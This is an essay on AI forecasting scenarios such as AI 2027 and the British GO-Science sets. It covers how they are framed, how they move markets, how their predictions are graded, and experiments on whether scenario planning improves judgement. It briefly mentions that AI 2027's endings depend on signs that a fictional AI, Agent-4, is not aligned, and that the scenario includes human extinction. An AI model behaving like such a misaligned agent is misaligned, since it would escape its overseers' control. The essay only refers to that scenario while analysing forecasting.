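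A story with two endings can suggest that they are equally likely, even if the writers never intended that, and a late fork makes everything before it look settled. AI 2027 splits over what to do with Agent-4, so a reader may not notice that the earlier theft of the American model was also uncertain. A short note at such points, such as "about one in three of us expected this", would help. If the distribution is in a separate supplement, conscientious readers can find it but others will rely on the story, which is roughly the problem with the IPCC's table of definitions.

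### AI 2027 and the year in its title

AI 2027 has supplements with many ranges, but its title gives a single year. Its five authors disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and some expected it after 2027.

A team can have a reason to set a scenario in 2027 even if it expects AGI later. Suppose a forecaster gives the arrival of AGI a 5 per cent chance in 2026, 18 in 2027, 14 in 2028, 11 in 2029 and 9 in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, so a storyline that needs one year might reasonably use it. But a title that names 2027 gives only the most likely year, and omits that the cumulative probability does not reach 50 per cent until 2030 and that there is a 77 per cent chance AGI arrives after 2027.

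The press often treated the year in AI 2027 as a prophecy. An Observer article, published a year after the scenario, first reports that the authors found it plausible for AI to surpass people in many tasks by 2027. The next paragraph refers to "that prophesied AGI moment" as one year away. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, in the Hungarian magazine Qubit, calls AI 2027 a detailed month-by-month forecast, then reports that the AI Futures Project intends such documents as strategic scenarios, not prophecies. It also describes both endings as bleak, although the authors wrote one to be more hopeful.

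Journalists who took *AI 2027* for a prediction had some excuse. It was built on forecasts that its authors were willing to defend, so "prediction" describes it better than "thought experiment". When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, it wrote that it had now "tried out both forecasting and planning", and *AI 2027* was the forecasting half.

This makes revisions harder to explain. According to the Observer, the authors published a self-assessment in February 2026 that put progress at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, though the scenario's title still contains the year 2027. To get the early end of that range, take the 33 months from the start of April 2025 to the end of 2027. At two-thirds of the pace, the same progress takes 49.5 months, until May 2029. Explaining a revision this way is better than just announcing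 a new date, because readers can see what the authors measured and repeat the calculation when the next measurement comes out.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is when dangerous AI arrives, whereas the year in *AI 2040* is the one to which governments delay superintelligence from 2030. Someone who has seen only the titles could conclude that the team had pushed its forecast back by 13 years. Labelling *AI 2040* a recommendation guards against this misreading and also changes how it can be criticized. Critics of a prediction have to show that the events are unlikely, but critics of a recommendation can accept that they are unlikely and argue that governments should aim for something else. The plan still depends on predictions, such as the 2030 date, which are just as uncertain when the whole is called a recommendation.

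Fewer people might have opened AI 2027 if its title had not included a year. Qubit reports that it spread quickly and that people debated it in Washington. In the same article, the authors expect AI companies to build systems smarter than people within the next one to ten years. That range summarizes their uncertainty more accurately than a single year, but it would make a poor title. A compromise is to keep the year in the title and give the range in a subtitle.

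### Scenarios that change what they describe

A scenario can affect the people it describes. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity and discuss it among the limits of current forecasting methods.

Some critics charge that stories about a race between the United States and China encourage the race. An American official who reads that a Chinese company is two months behind may decide that restraint is pointless. Her Chinese counterpart sees America speed up and does the same. Whether a story can have this effect depends on what the governments want. Suppose each gets the following payoffs, which are invented:

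| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A story that lowers the official's estimate from 75 to 60 per cent therefore changes her decision, and if the same happens in Beijing, the story comes true. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better for every value of *p*, and the governments would race with or without the story.

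Defenders reply that a warning can also prevent what it describes. If AI 2027 convinces both governments that a race could end in catastrophe, the payoff when both race might fall from 2 to −2. Holding back is then better for every value of *p*, even if each side expects the other to race. But AI 2027 describes both a two-month gap between rivals and human extinction, and which of these readers remember may depend on how hawkish or cautious they are.

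The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. Qubit recounts an informal poll by Kokotajlo of about 100 people, some 40 per cent of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its research, and the typical answer was three months. Respondents thought the company would give up only a third of that lead for safety. This suggests that people in the industry expect racing, but they may have expected it before anyone wrote a storyline. They answered by a show of hands, so they could have copied their neighbours.

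Warnings that work are hard to score for accuracy. Suppose the labour ministry publishes a scenario of mass layoffs and parliament responds by paying for retraining. If few clerks end up unemployed, the scenario will look alarmist. Its writers can protect themselves by stating the condition in advance ("if the government does nothing new"), as GO-Science does, but they should not explain away every wrong forecast by saying that the warning worked. If a warning did prevent layoffs, it should be possible to identify the budget vote or company decision that it changed.

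### The memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI has displaced masses of white-collar workers, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The next day the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points. DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason, and noted that its authors had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Small (2026) reports that shares in many of the companies the essay named fell sharply, with IBM down 13 per cent and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each down more than 9 per cent.

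Other commentators were more cautious about the cause. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said that fiction may have "partly caused" the dip. A commentator at TheStreet Pro wrote that the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to save his tariffs, and considered these attempts a real but smaller factor. According to FXStreet (2026), share prices were already stretched and investors were mainly correcting their positions.

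A scenario can move prices even if nobody expects it to happen. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of a 38 per cent fall by 2.6 percentage points, shares should immediately lose about 1 per cent. So a modest drop in the index is consistent with investors treating the memo as a scenario. IBM's drop is harder to explain this way. Even if the scenario would make the company worthless, investors would have to raise their estimate of the scenario's probability by 13 percentage points in a day to justify the drop. Either they overreacted or they had other reasons to sell.

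The evidence supports the claim that traders read the memo and that it contributed to the selling. The falls in the share prices of the companies it named are better evidence than the fall in the index, since tariffs don't obviously hurt software firms more than others. But fears about AI had hit several industries in the preceding weeks, and other AI news could have affected the same firms. Nobody can say how many of the 800 points were due to the memo. A researcher could narrow this down by comparing the hourly share prices of the named companies with those of similar companies the memo left out.

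The fall did not make the scenario come true, because its cause was different. In the memo, share prices collapse because people have lost their jobs and stopped spending. On that Monday, investors sold because they had read about the scenario, or about tariffs. A long enough fall could lead firms to cut jobs, but one bad day is not evidence of that.

Critics soon attacked the memo's economics. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, and the CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, collected other replies. Zvi Mowshowitz called the memo excellent speculative fiction, but argued that prices would fall along with wages, so real wealth would rise. He also objected that AI capable of everything the memo describes would amount to superintelligence, which would make ordinary economic analysis irrelevant. This objection concerns internal consistency, and is fair even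 for a text that doesn't claim to predict anything. Rupak Ghose asked whether one newsletter's ability to drive down share prices across a whole sector was now a greater danger to markets than AI.

The episode gives the labour ministry reason to consider when and how it publishes. A scenario that names real insurers and gives their layoffs by month could affect their share prices or lead clerks to resign, regardless of any caveats on the first page. Invented companies would serve the ministry's purpose just as well.

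### Scenarios go out of date

GO-Science prepared its first set of scenarios for a summit in November 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, when its 2023 starting point was already out of date. If the length of tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every seven months, it would have grown about fivefold in those 17 months. GO-Science published the replacement 14 months later.

The Centre for Future Generations' text uses information up to April 2025, so by October 2026 readers can compare the first year and a half it covers with what happened. A newcomer who doesn't notice the date may mistake that part for a description of the present, or dismiss the later years because the early ones look wrong.

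GO-Science tried to make its 2026 set of scenarios last longer by describing what people will still do better than AI in 2030, instead of following individual models. That should help, but GO-Science still defines its lowest capability score relative to the AI of June 2026, so a reader in 2028 would have to remember what that AI could do. The definition would age better if it named a few tasks that the best systems of June 2026 could not do.

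A publication date alone isn't enough, as the first British set shows. The ministry could print a line like this on every page, since people may copy single pages into presentations: "Evidence up to September 2026. Published January 2027. Next review July 2027, or earlier if AI agents pass our office-task test." When it revises the set, it should keep the old version available and list what changed and why. GO-Science's new report includes a table comparing the two sets. The old version also needs a notice saying it has been replaced, because people will keep finding it through old links and slides.

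## Evidence on whether scenario exercises work

A labour ministry that has paid for a set of scenarios could judge whether the exercise worked by three standards. *Better judgement* means officials' beliefs about AI and jobs are more accurate, or at least less overconfident, than before. *Better decisions* means the retraining budget does more good than the one the ministry would otherwise have chosen. *Agreement with later events* means what happened resembled what the scenarios described.

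A scenario can be useful for a decision without coming true. With the invented scores used earlier, a ministry should choose a small, expandable programme if it gives take-off a 10 per cent chance, and wait if it gives take-off only 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the take-off scenario therefore changes the decision even though it probably will not happen. At least four of five mutually exclusive scenarios must turn out wrong, however good the writers are. A set has failed more clearly if the world ends up outside its whole range, or if officials who used it were caught unprepared by something it should have covered. An exercise has also failed if one of its scenarios comes true but nobody acted on it.

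### Experiments on judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions for about two decades. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also reports experiments in which participants worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. In the Canadian exercise, they considered different ways Quebec might secede or the country might stay united. The more futures participants imagined, the more total probability they assigned, until their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent.

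An official at the ministry could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she first gives mass clerical layoffs by 2030 a 30 per cent chance. A workshop then asks her separately about each possible main cause, and she gives 20 per cent to AI agents, 15 to a recession, 10 to work moving abroad and 5 to mergers, which makes 50 per cent for layoffs. She also gives no layoffs a 65 per cent chance, so her total is 115. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100 puts layoffs at 43 per cent, well above her first answer, although she has learned no new facts.

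Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenario exercises distorted their estimates more than those of hedgehogs, probably because foxes were more willing to take each new story seriously. Their forecasts got worse because most of the dramatic changes they imagined did not happen.

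Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, reported a more favourable result in 1993. He asked management students for ranges around uncertain quantities before and after they built scenarios, and the ranges became wider. This is usually an improvement because people tend to be too sure of themselves. If an official's 90 per cent ranges are half as wide as they should be, and her errors follow a bell curve, they contain the true value only about 59 per cent of the time. Widening them by half raises this to 78 per cent. Tripling the original ranges raises it to 99 per cent, which makes her less sure than she should be.

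Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, "The course finds work for 600 of 1,000 clerks" sounds better than "the course leaves 400 of 1,000 clerks without work". In their experiment with management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the researchers' measure of decision quality. Nobody carried out the decisions, so the experiment can't show whether a real company would have done better.

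In field experiments with professionals rather than students, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked experts to judge long-term investments, such as transport infrastructure, before and after using scenarios. The experts' opinion of an investment tended to rise if it was useful in the scenario they had seen and to fall if it wasn't. Using several scenarios led them to favour more flexible investments, but it did not reliably make them less confident, as Schoemaker's result might suggest it would.

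Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence that scenarios reduce bias mixed. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A story makes a future easier to imagine, and people then find it more likely, as the conjunction experiments also showed. This helps someone who has to give a range for the number of clerks in 2030, because she remembers that the number could be much lower than she thought. But when she has to give probabilities for a list of events, the same effect makes her overestimate every event with a good story. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to correct another, but nobody controls how strong the correction is.

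The participants also differed. A student with no firm opinion about an industry can widen a range more easily than a professional whose confidence rests on 20 years in freight transport. The comparison group matters too, because scenario planning may do better than another planning exercise but worse than asking good forecasters for their first answer.

None of these experiments dealt with advanced AI, but they suggest an easy precaution. The ministry can ask officials for the probabilities of a few broad outcomes before and after the workshop, and query any total above 100%. The investment study is also a reason to show each official several scenarios, since a single scenario may just persuade them to favour whatever policy suits it.

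### Effects on organisations

It is harder to show that scenarios improve decisions in real organisations. Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette reviewed earlier reviews in *Types of scenario planning and their effectiveness* (2023). Researchers credit scenario planning with benefits such as learning and better strategic conversation, but they classify the methods inconsistently and have little firm evidence about which type produces which effect. A ministry therefore can't tell from this research whether a two-axis workshop or a cross-impact study is more likely to improve its budget.

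Comparing organisations that use scenarios with those that don't would not settle whether scenario exercises work. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, structured scenario planning is largely limited to organisations that can support their own foresight teams. Such organisations probably also have more money, better data and more time to think, any of which could improve their results.

Shell is the usual success story, and it has a similar problem. Its planners considered futures ranging from oil producers restricting supply to growth without a crisis, so at least one would have been close to the truth whether or not the embargo came. Judging whether the scenarios helped would require knowing what Shell decided differently because of them, what those decisions earned, and how many other companies used scenarios and gained nothing. If 20 companies adopt the method, and each has a 10 per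 cent chance of thriving for unrelated reasons, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one becomes a success story.

GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its AI scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, or at least convenient. The ministry could collect better evidence by recording its intended budget before the exercise and every change afterwards, with the reason. In 2030 it could then estimate what each change had cost or saved. Without that record, people will tend to misremember the successful changes as part of their original plan.

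### Grading AI 2027

AI scenarios can also be compared with events, and AI 2027 is unusually suitable because it contains so many dates and numbers. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland argues that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely, which would excuse some misses. But the AI Futures Project also gave predictive accuracy as its goal, so it is fair to score the scenario as a forecast.

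*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (February 2026), converts each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 100 per cent means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50 per cent means that it moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, is a rough example. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so a simple calculation puts the pace at about a third.

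| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Top American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

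The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are aggregated. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. The mean of all 15 is 75 per cent, and the median is 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58 and 66 per cent. This is sensible because they are less interested in how many chips companies have than in what the resulting AI can do. But the same data can yield figures from 58 to 84 per cent, so critics and admirers could each report the one that suits them.

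The length of coding tasks is an even clearer example. METR's measurements of the task length that AI can handle with 80 per cent success had risen at 66 per cent of the pace on the team's original published graph, which contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, the pace was 104 per cent. The 66 per cent figure is the right one for scoring what readers were told, though the 104 per cent figure is more informative about the model.

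One of the lowest scores was 17 per cent, for how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting level. In an invented example, a scenario predicts that the speed-up will rise from 1.3 to 1.5, but the writers later decide that it began at 1.1 and has since reached 1.33. It has grown by 0.23, more than the predicted 0.2, but it is only 0.03 above the original 1.3, so it scores 15 per cent. The low score correctly shows that the world is behind the scenario, but it doesn't measure how fast the speed-up is growing.

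Other claims were too easy or too vague to score. The team conceded that its passage about written rules for AI behaviour was already true at publication. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes seriously wrong. This matters because AI 2027's two endings depend on how OpenBrain responds to signs that Agent-4 is not aligned.

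A note from July 2026 put the pace nearer 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from the choice of predictions, because the team had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The update also lists failures. The biggest quantitative error was the prediction of how prominent AI would become in public opinion, at least on the survey the team had chosen. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened. The update still praises the section on early 2026, which is about the automation of coding.

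### Grading your own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote the predictions, chose how to score them and scored them. They also use the result to adjust their forecasts, and their reputations depend partly on it. Nothing in the February grading suggests that they flattered themselves. They published their spreadsheet and preferred 65 per cent to the 84 per cent they could have reported. Bias is more likely to come from small decisions that each seem reasonable, such as dropping a category or replacing a faulty graph.

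Outsiders have also checked the scenario's predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of them, reports that risks have tended to arrive before capabilities. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 were essentially fulfilled by the end of September. A one-month delay over five months implies about 83 per cent of the predicted pace, a more generous assessment than the scenario's writers later gave. Independent scorers avoid a conflict of interest, but they can still be lenient.

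Judging a scenario's accuracy also requires comparing it with other forecasts. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half. AI 2027 made much the same error on the benchmark and a smaller one on revenue, although it predicted the revenue of one company rather than a combined total.

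An accurate forecast for 2025 may also be weak evidence that the same forecaster is right about 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them puts less weight on benchmarks. Events in 2025 could not show which of them was right.

### Ahead of schedule and a hundred times too high

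In November 2026 the same scenario received two very different verdicts. The first followed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before that (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

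Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that level five months later. The estimate differed more from their own model's forecast than from the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such an acceleration by then. They now expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

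The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The result is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that gain, its contribution is about 1.24 instead of 1.7.

The second verdict came from the writer Ramez Naam, who used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success. Naam estimates that AI 2027 overstates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Closing a hundredfold gap would take fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years if task length doubled every four months. But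 Naam finds that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than that from June to October. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Both verdicts could be right. The Indian Express reports that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from researchers using AI as an assistant. An assistant that handles hundreds of ten-minute tasks a day could speed up a laboratory considerably even if it couldn't finish a week-long project alone. AI 2027's task lengths also referred to tests like METR's, and Naam acknowledges that its writers had warned of a gap between such tests and real work. His criticism is therefore more useful as advice to the scenario's readers than as a measure of its accuracy. The labour ministry should take that advice, because employers will give AI agents real office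 work, with unclear instructions and faulty tools.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's 2021 storyline can be checked against more years of events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but the storyline placed this in mid-2024. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than in the storyline. The expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

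This is an informal judgement by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on AI 2027, and it doesn't give a hit rate. To calculate one, someone would have to extract every claim from the text, including the dull ones, and decide which were already obvious in 2021. A prediction that language models would improve deserves less credit than one that names the kind of product people would build with them. The best comparison would be with other well-informed people's predictions from the time, but few of them wrote down five years of events in such detail. Both dated misses were too late, while AI 2027's early misses were mostly too early, so Kokotajlo's storylines don't seem to be consistently early or late.

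### The British assumptions of 2023

The British scenarios run to 2030, so nobody can yet tell which of them will prove most accurate, but the 2026 replacement shows which assumptions GO-Science no longer wanted to rely on.

| In the 2023 set | In the 2026 set | Probable reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI might improve only somewhat between the early 2020s and 2030 | Even if progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Events |
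| Narrow systems disrupt the workforce | General systems that match most people at most cognitive tasks do so | Events |
| The dominance of a few companies might weaken in the longer term | It will probably last or grow until 2030, while cheaper models spread behind it | Events and judgement |
| Job losses are part of how much people use AI | Job losses are a separate uncertainty | Criticism from reviewers |
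| No scenario is largely favourable | One scenario combines growth with a labour market that adapts | A choice of design |

Only the first three rows are much use for comparing the old set with events. The clearest case is *AI Disappoints*, in which investors lose interest. In reality, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Investors could still lose interest before 2030, but AI would already be far more capable than the scenario allows.

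The five critical uncertainties lasted better, and GO-Science kept them with small adjustments. This is only modest evidence that the workshops had identified the right subjects, because the headings are so broad. Capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation would also have suited scenarios about nuclear power in 1955. The evidence under the headings did not last, and GO-Science rewrote all of it. GO-Science had warned in the first report that parts of it might soon become dated.

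The outdated parts of the old scenario set matter mainly if they misled the departments that used it. A plan that had to work in both *AI Disappoints* and *Unpredictable Advanced AI* may have held up quite well over the past three years, because the second scenario made officials consider very capable systems. A plan built around narrow automation tools may now be badly out of date. GO-Science could find out by asking departments which scenarios they used in 2024 and what they would now do differently.

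### A test that would settle more

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of scenarios from the effects of money, talent and hindsight. The labour ministry and several other departments could recruit officials and assign them at random to three groups. All three would receive the same evidence about AI and spend the same amount of time on it. One group would work through a set of scenarios, another would study forecasts with ranges, and the third would only discuss the evidence.

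The organisers would fix the tasks and the scoring before anyone read anything:

1. **Probabilities.** Officials estimate the chances of about 30 events that will be settled within two years, such as a court holding an employer liable for an AI agent's mistake. A few questions cover sets of outcomes that exclude one another, to see whether the totals exceed 100 per cent.
2. **Ranges.** They give 90 per cent ranges for quantities such as the number of vacancies for clerks. Good ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten and are no wider than necessary.
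3. **A budget.** They divide a sum among several programmes. An outside panel has already written down how well each programme would do under different conditions.
4. **A surprise.** Six months later, they see what has happened since and may revise the budget.

The usual measure of accuracy for the probabilities is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Somebody who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower average scores are better. The surprise tests whether scenarios help people notice change and adapt, as their supporters claim, which a test of forecasting accuracy alone would miss.

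Detecting a moderate difference between two groups, about 0.3 standard deviations, takes roughly 175 people in each, so three groups need about 525. Officials who share an office would compare notes, so the organisers should assign whole teams to the same group. With teams of five whose members' answers have a correlation of 0.1, this raises the total by 40 per cent, to about 735. That is a lot of officials, but possible for a large government.

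People with no connection to the scenarios or the forecasts should do the scoring, without knowing which group gave which answer. The grading of AI 2027 also suggests that the organisers should publish the weight of each question in advance, keep the original baseline even if they later think it was wrong, and report every question, including those that turned out to be badly worded. If they correct a mistake, they can publish both the original and corrected scores.

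One such experiment would cover only one stretch of history. If AI progress sped up during those two years, officials who had just read about a take-off might forecast well by luck. The organisers would have to repeat the experiment from new starting dates, with scenarios by different teams and questions on subjects that don't all depend on the pace of AI. Two years of questions also can't show whether scenarios prepare a government for a once-in-a-generation event. An experiment that began in January 2027 would produce its first full results in early 2029, in time to improve the ministry's next set of scenarios but too late for the retraining budget it has to set now.
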